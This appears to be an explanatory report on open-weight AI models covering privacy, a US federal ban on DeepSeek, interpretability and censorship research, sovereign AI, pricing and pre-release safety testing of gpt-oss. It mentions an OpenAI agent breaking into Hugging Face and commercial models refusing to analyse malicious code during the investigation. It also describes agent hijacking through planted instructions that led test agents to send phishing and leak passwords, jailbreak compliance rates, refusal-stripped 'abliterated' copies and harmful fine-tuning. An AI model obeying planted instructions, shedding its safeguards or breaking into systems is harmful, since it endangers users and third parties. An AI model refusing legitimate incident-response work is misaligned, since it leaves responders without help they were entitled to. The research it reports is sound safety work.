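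### When local operation keeps prompts private

Weights are only numbers, so a prompt can leak only through the people who control the machine, the people who can connect to it, or the software that handles the text.

| Where R1 runs | Who can read the prompts | What privacy depends on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app or website | DeepSeek and the companies it uses | DeepSeek's practices and Chinese law |
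| Another company's servers | That company | Its contract, its security and the law where it operates |
| A server that the user rents and sets up | The user and, in principle, the cloud company | The user's settings and the cloud company's conduct |
| The user's own machine, with no online tools | Anyone who can get into the machine | The user's own security |
| The user's own machine, with online tools | Also the services that the tools contact | What the tools send |

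Users who switch from DeepSeek to another host still send their prompts to a third party. A European hospital may have good reason to prefer a European host, which it can sue and which its own regulator can inspect. But if the hospital's rules forbid sharing records with any third party, it can't send them to either host.

People who run the model themselves also have to secure it. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet, with more than a million lines of logs that included users' chats. Individuals make similar mistakes. In *Silent Brothers* (2026), the security research groups SentinelLABS and Censys reported finding about 175,000 machines on the public internet running Ollama, a popular program for local models. Ollama normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so in most cases somebody had probably changed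 that setting. Strangers can use an exposed server, though it does not necessarily reveal old conversations. Nearly half of these servers also offered tool calling, which lets a model run programs or fetch data, so a stranger might gain access to more than the model.

Tools can also leak data from a machine that is closed to outsiders. If a local assistant searches the web for a patient's symptoms, the search company receives the symptoms. An attacker can also cause a leak by planting instructions in a web page or email that the assistant will read, which is called agent hijacking. In *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), CAISI found that agents running on a May 2025 update of R1 were on average 12 times more likely to follow planted instructions than agents running on leading American models. In the simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away the user's passwords.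 A person who runs R1 at home to keep documents private, and then connects it to their email, may be worse off than with a hosted model that resists such instructions better.

A local model keeps prompts private if its owner controls the machine, nobody else can connect to it, and no other program passes the text on. The last two conditions hold while the machine is disconnected from the network. Even then, the program running the model may save conversations on the disk, where a thief or another user could find them.

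Running R1 locally does not protect people whose personal details were in the training data, which the model may have memorised. It also does not exempt an organisation from privacy law. A company that uses R1 on its own servers to sort job applications is responsible under the GDPR for what it does with the applicants' data, with no provider to share that responsibility.

### An American order that also covers the weights

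The US government later went further than the privacy regulators. On July 24, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they already had. The order became public on October 19, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) sets out the terms. The order also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", so an agency may have to remove an American company's product that uses R1, even if the product never connects to DeepSeek. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception and needed a compelling justification, such as harm to a critical mission.

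Most of the department's reasons apply only to the hosted service. It pointed out that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the government has broad powers to access companies' data, and that the service collects personal information and may track its users. Only one of the main reasons, that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", would apply to a copy of R1 on an agency's own server.

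Malware in the weights is unlikely because DeepSeek published R1 in safetensors, a file format that stores numbers and labels and cannot carry a program. The loading code that comes with a model could be malicious, but engineers can read it before they run it.

There is better evidence of vulnerabilities in the programs that R1 writes. The security company CrowdStrike ran the full model on its own systems and gave it coding tasks, some of which mentioned a political subject irrelevant to the code. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that 19% of R1's programs had severe vulnerabilities when the request mentioned no such subject, and 27.2% did when the request said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's line, but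 nobody has confirmed that explanation. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had intended the effect. An agency that used R1 to write software would have the same problem whichever server it ran the model on.

The order relies on the agencies' control over their own purchases and computers, so the department does not have to find every copy of R1. It still has to know which products contain the model. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, describes tracking these third-party implementations as a major challenge and adds that the order does not affect private computers or personal use.

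### What researchers could examine

With the weights, CrowdStrike could run its coding tasks on the model alone, without any filters that DeepSeek had placed around it in the API. Other researchers examined what happens inside the network. Casper and colleagues name R1 as a release that made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier.

Goodfire, an American company that studies the internal workings of AI models, used a sparse autoencoder on the full R1. For each token, a layer of R1 produces a list of 7,168 numbers, h. A single number rarely means anything by itself, because R1 spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller network that learns a large set of patterns, d₁, d₂ and so on, and approximates h as f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with nearly all the f values at zero. Researchers then look at the texts in which a pattern is active and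 guess what it represents. To check the guess, they strengthen the pattern while R1 is running and see whether R1's behaviour changes as expected.

In *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025), Goodfire describes a pattern that became active when R1 abandoned a line of reasoning and went back. It also found, unexpectedly, that strengthening a pattern had little effect until R1 had written its usual opening words, which restate the user's question, and that strengthening a pattern too much sometimes returned R1 to its normal behaviour. These observations come from selected examples, so they are better as leads for further research than as an account of how R1 reasons.

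Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) were more systematic in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, though they used distilled versions of R1. They gave the models 500 tasks in ten categories and labelled the passages in which a model expressed uncertainty, tried an example or went back on an earlier step. For each behaviour, they compared the network's average activity in those passages with its activity elsewhere. Adding the difference while the model was running made the behaviour more common, and subtracting it had the opposite effect, which is evidence that the activity helps cause the behaviour. They could have labelled the passages using an API that returns only text, but they could not have measured or changed the network's activity that way.

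Safety tests depend less on access to the weights, because a tester can send harmful requests to any chatbot and count the refusals. Cisco still ran R1 on its own machines, which kept its prompts away from DeepSeek. Its paper, *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models* (2025), tested the model with 50 harmful requests chosen at random from a standard collection, using an automated method to try to get round its refusals. R1 complied with all 50. OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26%, GPT-4o with 86% and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with 96%. With only 50 requests, the difference between R1 and Llama is two answers and could easily be chance. The test shows that R1's safeguards were weak, but not that they were uniquely weak.

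Later that year, CAISI found a wider gap. It downloaded the updated R1 and ran it on its own servers. When testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, so readers may wonder whether it chose tests that favored American models. They can check, because anyone with enough hardware can run the same weights.

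Anyone who runs the published weights can also read the model's reasoning, whereas OpenAI at the time showed users only summaries of its models' reasoning. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, judged R1's written reasoning a greater safety concern than its final answers. A model might refuse in its final answer after writing much of what the user wanted in its reasoning. A host that checks only final answers would miss this.

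### Measuring and removing political censorship

R1 avoids or distorts subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and the status of Taiwan. In April 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives said that DeepSeek altered or suppressed up to 85% of responses to suit the Communist Party. Such figures depend heavily on which questions testers ask, and a user with ordinary questions would see far less censorship. The committee attributed the censorship to both automated filtering of responses and biases built into the model, Radio Free Asia reports.

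Access to the weights made it possible to distinguish filtering by DeepSeek's app from censorship in the model itself. In *Here's How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works* (2025), the *Wired* journalist Zeyi Yang compared R1 in DeepSeek's app, on the servers of the American host Together, and on a private computer. The app sometimes began an answer and then replaced it with a refusal, which indicated a separate filter. This did not happen on Together or the private computer, but R1 still gave slanted answers there, so part of the censorship was in the weights. Running R1 outside DeepSeek's app therefore keeps prompts off DeepSeek's servers but removes only part of the censorship.

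When CrowdStrike asked R1 to write software for the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, the model refused 45% of the time. Before refusing, it often wrote a full plan for the program in its reasoning.

Perplexity tried to correct the weights themselves. In *Open-sourcing R1 1776* (2025), the company says that experts identified about 300 topics that China censors. It collected 40,000 prompts on these topics in several languages, trained R1 further on factual answers, and published the new model, R1 1776, for anyone to download. Perplexity tested it on more than 1,000 questions and reported that it answered sensitive ones without evasion and did about as well as the original in mathematics and reasoning. An American company thus changed the political behaviour of a Chinese model within a month of its release, without asking its developer.

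Perplexity had evaluated its altered version of R1 itself, and a later study found a weakness in that version. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic search for subjects that a model refuses to discuss. The search was first tried on Tulu 3, whose developers had published its refusal training data, so the researchers knew which topics it should find. With 1,000 prompts, it found 31 of 36. The researchers then tested models with 70 billion weights. On some subjects, the distilled R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave what looked like a memorised official answer. Perplexity's version did not, but some refusals returned in a quantised copy. People running such copies could wrongly believe that their model was uncensored.

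Spain's Multiverse Computing published another altered version of R1 in November 2025, 55% smaller than the original. The company tested it with about 25 questions on restricted subjects and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge the answers. Thomas Cao of Tufts University told *MIT Technology Review* that so few questions could not show that a model was free of censorship, because Chinese controls affect every stage from collecting the data to the final training. Nobody outside DeepSeek can check the earliest stages, because DeepSeek did not publish R1's training data.

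The access that lets people study and correct a model also lets them remove its safeguards. Whether a change counts as a correction depends on who judges it. Perplexity removed behaviour that Chinese regulators demand and most of its customers regard as a defect. Someone else may regard a refusal to help with a cyberattack as a defect, and DeepSeek is no more able to stop that person from removing it than it was to stop Perplexity.

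### What special access to hosted models can replace

Developers of closed models could give researchers some of the same access without publishing the weights. They can exempt approved researchers from filters, let them fine-tune the model on the company's servers, or record the model's internal activity for them. It is unclear how much research would be lost if researchers had only this kind of access.

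*The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, is an example of the most demanding work. The researchers had three open-weight models, from Google, Alibaba and Meta, play 275 characters and recorded the network's activity for each. The characters differed mainly in how far they were from the model's ordinary role as a helpful assistant. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, pushed the models away from that role, and they were then more likely to give harmful answers. When the researchers kept the activity within its normal range, harmful answers to role-play attacks fell by roughly half, with little effect on the models' other abilities.

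Tse and colleagues note that ordinary APIs do not allow such work. A provider could build an interface for it, and staff at a closed laboratory can do it on their own models. But other researchers could then repeat the experiment only if the provider gave them access too.

Special access works better where the only obstacle is a model's refusal to do a task. After OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code. The staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. They did not need to look inside the model, so an exemption from the filters would have been enough if they had arranged it beforehand, but people dealing with a break-in cannot wait for approval.

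Approval also depends on what a researcher wants to study. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some providers give special access for defensive security research, but that academics who study offensive abilities find it much harder to get. Providers have good reason to be careful, since they cannot easily tell a researcher's attack from a criminal's. They also have a stake in the findings and can end the access. Even a willing provider may have to end it, as Anthropic did when the June 2026 order cut off its Mythos 5 partners.

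Still, open weights are no substitute for access to closed models. Research on R1 cannot establish whether Claude or GPT has the same faults, and the most capable models are usually closed. Weights also do not show how a hosted service behaves as a whole, with its filters, tools and agent permissions. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, argues that safety increasingly depends on this whole system. Outsiders need the provider's permission to test it, whereas they can study a published model even if its developer would never have approved them.

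## Why governments, companies and individuals run their own models

The shutdown of June 2026 gave customers abroad a reason to hold their own copies of model weights, but many had started doing so earlier and for other reasons. Governments want models that know their languages and that no foreign company can withdraw. Companies mainly want smaller bills, and people who run models at home want privacy and a model that stays the same. Being able to move a model elsewhere gives all of them some power over their current supplier, but much less over the few companies that train the next model or make the chips.

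### Governments and the sovereign AI index

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks "sovereign AI" projects, in which governments invest in their own AI infrastructure, models or data. The first edition of its *Sovereign AI Index*, published in April 2026, listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions. For a project to qualify, a government must have documented its support, contributed something material and declared a national purpose. When the budget is public, a model project also needs at least $250,000 of government money. The index excludes the United States and China. It also excludes contracts that only buy access to a commercial model, so it cannot show how many governments found a hosted model sufficient.

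Fifty of the 139 projects involved language models. Chavez (2026), who helped compile the index, breaks them down in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. Of the 40 that disclosed their approach, 17 trained a model from scratch, 19 built on an existing open-weight model, and four did both. Some of the 23 projects that used existing models used more than one, for a total of 36 uses. Meta's Llama accounts for 14 of these, models from the French company Mistral for seven, Google's Gemma for six and Alibaba's Qwen for five. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM and Chile's Latam-GPT both started from Llama.

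According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, most governments care less about having developed a model than about being able to run, modify and govern it at home, without depending on a foreign company's API or licence terms. Fine-tuning a published model is a cheap way to get that control. Chatham House adds that the CLOUD Act of 2018 pushes other countries towards domestic computers and open models, because it allows American authorities to compel companies based in the United States to hand over data.

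The June shutdown strengthened these worries. Stanford University and the Carnegie Endowment held a workshop on the subject five days after the order. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that the reaction abroad was mostly about Washington having a "kill switch", although the incident had also shown that models might be dangerous. By mid-2026 the index had grown to 184 projects in 67 countries. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) finds that the number of models trained from scratch has roughly doubled every year, because more governments fear being cut off.

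These domestically trained models are far weaker than frontier models, but some are good enough for the tasks they are used for. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the fine-tuned model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout. According to the Stanford memo, countries are likely to still want access to frontier models for some purposes, but many have not worked out which tasks need one.

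### Companies and the open-weights letter

On July 24, 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and 21 other organisations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Days earlier, reports had said that the Trump administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models. The letter asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It argues on behalf of customers that companies investing in AI do not want to become "locked into a single provider" or lose the knowledge they build up. It says open weights let them keep control of their data and run a model wherever they need it. They can also save expensive frontier models for difficult problems and use cheaper, specialised ones for everything else. The letter gives no figures for these claims. It concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to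 trace.

Many signatories of the open-weights letter would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, and Dell sells the servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* says that none of the original signatories sells access to a closed frontier model. That is true of most of them, but Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. The longer list in Microsoft's copy of the letter adds hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, which depend on other companies publishing weights. It also includes large buyers of AI, such as Uber, Spotify and Siemens, which would gain from lower prices.

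*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 signatories to the open letter by early August. *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026) suggests that a company's source of income helps predict its position. Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign. But Google and OpenAI, which also earn most of their money from closed models, joined within days, even though OpenAI had warned Washington about strong Chinese open models (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). Commercial interest does not make the letter's claims false, but customers' purchases are better evidence about them than suppliers' signatures.

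Some large companies are moving AI work to open models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, citing the *Financial Times*, reports in *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026) that AT&T runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and wants to reach 70% within a year. In January, the dating app Tinder expected to spend about $1 million on AI over the year. By July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year, and it has begun sending some user requests to open-weight models. Its technology chief thinks today's frontier models are good enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks, so once open models reach that level, the company will have less reason to pay for frontier models.

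A company that runs its own model has to secure it and monitor its use. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide by the law firm Cooley, warns that such a company may also have no provider to compensate it if the model's output infringes a copyright or discriminates against a customer.

### Individuals on r/LocalLLaMA

The best account of private users is *Open AI in the Wild*, a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA. The researchers collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments written between March 2023 and January 2025. They used software to group the posts into 56 topics and kept 23. They then closely read 134 posts and 2,270 comments from heavily discussed threads and labelled the reasons people gave for and against open models.

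Reliability was one reason to run models locally. One member complained that unannounced API changes had broken their workflows. Another used a model in therapy and needed to keep patients' words on a local machine. Many disliked commercial models' refusals and wanted to set their own limits for work, horror stories or erotic role-play. They worried little about misuse, arguing that bad actors will exist with or without open models.

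The main deterrents were difficult installation and weaker performance, especially in languages other than English. Members disagreed about cost. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home had used $20 of electricity, compared with $400 for the cheapest API. Another calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to recover its price. Both can be right, because the first figure excludes the price of the computer. At a saving of $380 per 8 billion tokens, a $2,000 computer pays for itself after about 42 billion tokens, which is roughly what AT&T processes in a day and far more than most households will ever need.

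The study cannot show how common any of these views is, because the forum attracts enthusiasts, the researchers favoured its busiest threads, and the data end ten days after the release of DeepSeek R1. But the study does explain why people put up with the inconvenience of running their own models. For most of them, saving money was probably a weaker reason than control.

### How portability disciplines a supplier

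A supplier can raise its price until customers do better by leaving. Suppose it charges p dollars per million tokens, while a rival charges p′ for a service that is just as good. The customer uses q million tokens a month, plans T months ahead, and would pay a one-off cost S to move. Moving makes sense if

(p − p′) × q × T > S,

so the supplier can charge at most about p′ + S/(qT).

Open weights lower this limit in two ways. Other hosts can sell the same model, so the customer has a true equivalent at a known price p′. Switching hosts also takes little work, because the customer's prompts, tests and fine-tuned weights still work. A customer leaving a closed model has to adopt a different one. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) notes that even when two models score alike, the customer may have to rework prompts, safeguards and automated workflows. *The Reaction of Financial Markets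 to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) adds that switching also means losing past conversations and reconnecting tools and access rights.

By the same formula, the heaviest users save the most. At a difference of ten cents per million tokens, a company that uses 45 billion tokens a day, as AT&T does, would save about $1.6 million a year, enough to pay engineers to arrange the move. Someone who uses a million tokens a day would save $36.50 a year.

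Portability also protects users from losing access when a developer withdraws a model, as routinely happens with hosted models. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) find in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that developers typically stop serving a model version after 16 months.

Open weights give less complete protection against silent changes, because a host can alter how it runs a model without telling anyone, for example by quantising the weights to save money. But the customer can run the published weights and compare the answers, which customers of a closed model can't do because they don't have the weights.

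### What prices and switching show

Competition between hosts grew quickly. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that the number of hosts on the OpenRouter marketplace rose from 27 to 90 during 2025. More than 20 of them offered some of the same models.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, sent the same tasks to rival hosts of six open models. Prices for one model differed by up to 8.8 times. At the median, customers who chose the cheapest reliable host with accuracy within five percentage points of the best paid half as much as they would have at the most expensive host. But in five of 18 combinations of model and task, the cheapest host's accuracy was more than five points below the best. One host's copy of Llama 3.3 70B was nearly normal on knowledge questions but failed badly at multi-step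 reasoning. In repeat tests over the next six weeks, the best choice sometimes changed, usually because a host had become overloaded, recovered or left the market. Customers therefore have to keep testing hosts to benefit from competition.

Customers respond to price when choosing between hosts of the same model. Demirer and colleagues estimate that if one host cuts its price for a model by 10%, its sales of that model rise by slightly more than 10%. The response looks much weaker across different models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This second figure is a correlation across models of different quality, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the contrast is what one would expect if switching hosts is easier than switching models.

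In 2025 most customers stayed with closed models despite the large savings open models offered. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar ability, yet handled less than 30% of OpenRouter's tokens. Another team, whose work MIT Sloan summarises, estimated that moving work to suitable open models would save about $25 billion a year worldwide. That estimate relies on benchmark scores, and customers may have had good reasons, not reflected in those scores, to prefer closed models.

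Use shifted toward open-weight models in 2026. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that in August they processed 56% of the tokens passing through a gateway run by the software company Vercel, but received 14% of the estimated spending. These figures imply that customers paid about an eighth as much per token for open models as for closed ones. On OpenRouter, the investor Tunguz put the open share at 69% in June. Some of this use was probably new work rather than work moved from closed suppliers. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that its weekly traffic grew from 5.4 trillion tokens to 250 trillion in a year, mostly because of AI agents. Both services attract developers who find switching easy, so large companies with negotiated contracts may behave differently.

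It is hard to show that open weights force closed suppliers to charge less. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that they limit what closed suppliers can charge even if no customers switch, because customers could. Zhang and colleagues, who followed OpenRouter's prices from 2024 to 2026, found that suppliers rarely changed the price of a model already on sale. The price of a given level of ability fell by about 70% a year because new models offered more for the money. Closed suppliers therefore seem to respond to competition by releasing better-value models, but the data do not separate the effect of open models from that of closed rivals.

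Providers can also raise prices after customers have adopted a model, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025 and DeepSeek did with V4 Flash in August 2026. Gemini's customers could pay more or change models. If a model's weights are public, as DeepSeek's usually are, customers can also look for a cheaper host.

### Whether openness spreads power

The July letter also says that open weights prevent the gains from AI from being "concentrated in a few hands". Open weights have created many hosts and let dozens of governments adapt a strong model, but they have done less to spread the means to train one. The Vercel figures show that closed developers still receive most of the money, which helps them pay for the next round of training.

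Everyone who runs a model also needs chips. Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index. CNAS concludes that a country which builds its own data centre to escape American clouds only shifts its dependence from one part of the American industry to another. The largest open models increase this dependence, since few users own enough hardware to run them.

Licences are a smaller risk. Cooley notes that developers increasingly write their own licences, which may limit commercial use, require branding or forbid customers from training a competing model on the output. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own staff may need further permission to sell the result. Developers normally change the terms only for new versions, so a user who accepts a permissive licence can usually keep the current model but cannot count on the same terms for its successor.

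An organisation that runs its own model depends most on whoever trains the model's successor. *Project Greenhouse*, from the University of Waterloo, warns of this "dead end". The organisation can go on fine-tuning its old copy, but it cannot rebuild the model without the developer's private materials. Even if the developer keeps publishing, the organisation may be left without a suitable replacement, because new versions may have a tighter licence or focus on abilities it does not need. The Waterloo team proposes using models whose data, code and training methods are all public.

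How soon a lack of upgrades matters depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model's share of programming work halves in about nine weeks as better models arrive, but they found no decline in translation. A company that sells a coding assistant would soon lose customers if its model stopped improving, whereas Ticino's translator could remain useful for years.

One reply to the argument is that users can change developers. A government that built on Llama can start again from Mistral or Qwen and reuse the data it collected in its own language, though it must repeat the fine-tuning. This works only while several developers keep publishing strong models. Another reply comes from members of r/LocalLLaMA who care more about usable weights than full disclosure. One called the materials for retraining a language model "economically useless", because hardly anyone could afford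 to use them.

The Waterloo team's results partly support that second reply. The team trained a competitive reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance, on a handful of graphics chips, but considers it unrealistic to compete with industrial laboratories on general abilities. National programmes have more money and still struggle. About two-thirds of the models that governments have trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion weights, while Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Full disclosure therefore offers a way out of the dead end for narrow tasks, and for groups of countries willing to share the cost of training. For most users, the practical safeguard is a supply of open models from competing developers.

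That supply depends on companies that may earn nothing directly from it. In the spring of 2026 Meta said that its new model, Muse Spark, was not suitable for open release in its current form, and Chavez warned that many national projects might have to find another base model. In October Meta published the weights of a version called Muse Spark Open, three days after launching a stronger closed model. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, notes that Meta makes no money directly from either model. The governments that had built on Llama had a new American model to use, but they had no say in whether Meta published it.

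## gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro: what a developer can do before release

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, it can choose the training data, test the model, delay its release or offer it only as a hosted service. Afterwards it can only advise the people who hold copies. OpenAI and Moonshot AI have described how they used the time before release. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained private copies to be as dangerous as it could make them and measured the result. The test gave it reasonable grounds to publish, but could only cover the methods available at the time. Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, Moonshot AI removed material about cyberattacks from the later stages of training, but the model remained very good at hacking.

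### Why control has to come first

The provider of a hosted model can correct its safeguards as it learns how people get around them, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. A safeguard in an open-weight model has to work from the day of release, against people who can change the weights, for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

According to Casper and colleagues, a developer can try selecting the training data so that the model never learns certain things, using training methods meant to make safeguards harder to remove, and testing versions altered in the ways an attacker might alter them. It can also release the model in stages, starting with hosted access. Z.ai did this in August 2026, when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

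Training a model to refuse unsafe requests is the most familiar safeguard, but it is the weakest one for an open-weight model because the underlying ability remains. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a copy of gpt-oss was rewarded for answering unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it did as well as before on difficult science questions. Outsiders soon did much the same. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count hundreds of "abliterated" versions of gpt-oss, which are copies with the refusals removed. OpenAI had expected this, so it based its case for publishing on what the model was unable to do.

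### How OpenAI looked for the worst case

The larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion weights and runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its release to run more safety tests. Developers of earlier open models, including Google and Meta, had mainly reported how often their models refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI object that refusal rates describe the published version of a model, while a determined attacker will use an altered one.

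OpenAI asked how capable gpt-oss could become in biology and hacking if an attacker fine-tuned it for harm, and whether publishing it would give attackers something that other open models did not. The imagined attacker had technical skill, specialised data and computing time worth millions of dollars, but could not train a model of this quality from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI used its own reinforcement-learning system, which was probably better than anything a real attacker had. After removing the model's refusals, it trained two versions further, one on biology and web browsing and the other on hacking competitions, and published neither.

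OpenAI judged the results against the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI was already treating the hosted product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. It mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model it had placed below High. For the biology tests, it used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to approximate what attackers might get by tricking the public version. It also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, the May 2025 update of DeepSeek R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

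The table combines the paper's results with the expert scores in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Expert score | gpt-oss after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for a group's consensus | Between the two, and one point above o3 |
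| Finding faults in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median) | Below the experts and o3 |
| Finding faults in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below the experts and o3, above the other open models |
| Professional hacking competitions | Not measured | Below o3, and barely better than before the fine-tuning |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | Not measured | 0% without hints, the same as o3 |

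Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The fine-tuned model could write well about biological threats but was worse than specialists at working out why an experiment had failed. This weakness matters because a novice with good written instructions would still run into practical problems. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the R1 update with a browser.

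Neither removing refusals nor adding a browser helped much with hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused these exercises, and the fine-tuned version did not try the browser 74% of the time. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses in managing its time, using its tools and sticking with promising approaches. Repeated attempts improved its results slowly, and Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 tries per task to solve 75% of the professional challenges. Someone searching for flaws in a private copy of a program could make that many attempts, but someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed probably could not.

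OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. It also concluded that the model might add a little to what open models could do in biology, but would not advance them significantly. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the other open models, because OpenAI did not give them the harmful fine-tuning or, in its own tests, a browser. With the same treatment, they would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss's lead would have been smaller.

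### The reviewers and the moving baseline

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the AI evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. They received an early draft and unpublished details of the fine-tuning, and had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent. Partly in response, it added training material on faulty laboratory procedures and wrote the test using unpublished procedures, which the model could not have seen. It declined to repeat every test with the model making several attempts and keeping the best, because it expected little gain.

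Özcan and colleagues criticize OpenAI for making its decision under its own internal framework, without external oversight. Outsiders did examine the work, and OpenAI changed it in response to some of their advice, but they could not stop the release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided whether the model had reached a threshold that OpenAI had set.

The assessment of marginal risk also depended on which models competitors released during the tests. SecureBio compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with the R1 update, the strongest open model available at the time, and found gpt-oss generally better. Alibaba and Moonshot then released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which OpenAI found about as capable in biology as the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The model card cites these newer models as grounds for concluding that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art, although gpt-oss itself had become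 no safer in the meantime.

This reasoning is sound for one release but can go wrong over a series of them. Suppose ten developers in turn publish a model that scores three points higher than the last. Each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but together they raise the score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to judge absolute risk as well. They do this themselves by using the High threshold, but other developers do not have to. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, and Özcan and colleagues note that neither presented a comparable test.

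### What a test before release cannot cover

Let C(t) be the greatest harmful ability anyone can get from a fixed set of weights with the tools, data and methods available at time t. A test before release gives a lower bound on C(0), because the testers may miss the best method. C(t) can rise as people invent new methods and keep the old ones. A developer would need to know the highest value C(t) will reach while the model is still worth using for harm, and nobody can measure that in advance.

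OpenAI's researchers list several ways they may have fallen short even of C(0). Their training data were small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. The programs they built around the model were basic, though other research had found that splitting an attack among cooperating agents improves results. Better programs might matter most for hacking, because they could help with time management and tool use without any change to the weights. The researchers also did not try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

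However, an old model becomes less attractive to attackers as newer ones appear. An attacker in late 2026 has little reason to spend millions of dollars improving gpt-oss when far stronger weights are free to download. The marginal risk of a release can therefore fall even while C(t) rises, but only because somebody has published a more capable model.

Tests also become less reassuring as models improve. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In the same month, February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that after extensive tests it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could keep monitoring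 how customers used the model, but the developer of an open-weight model with the same uncertain result would have to decide whether to release it based on the tests alone.

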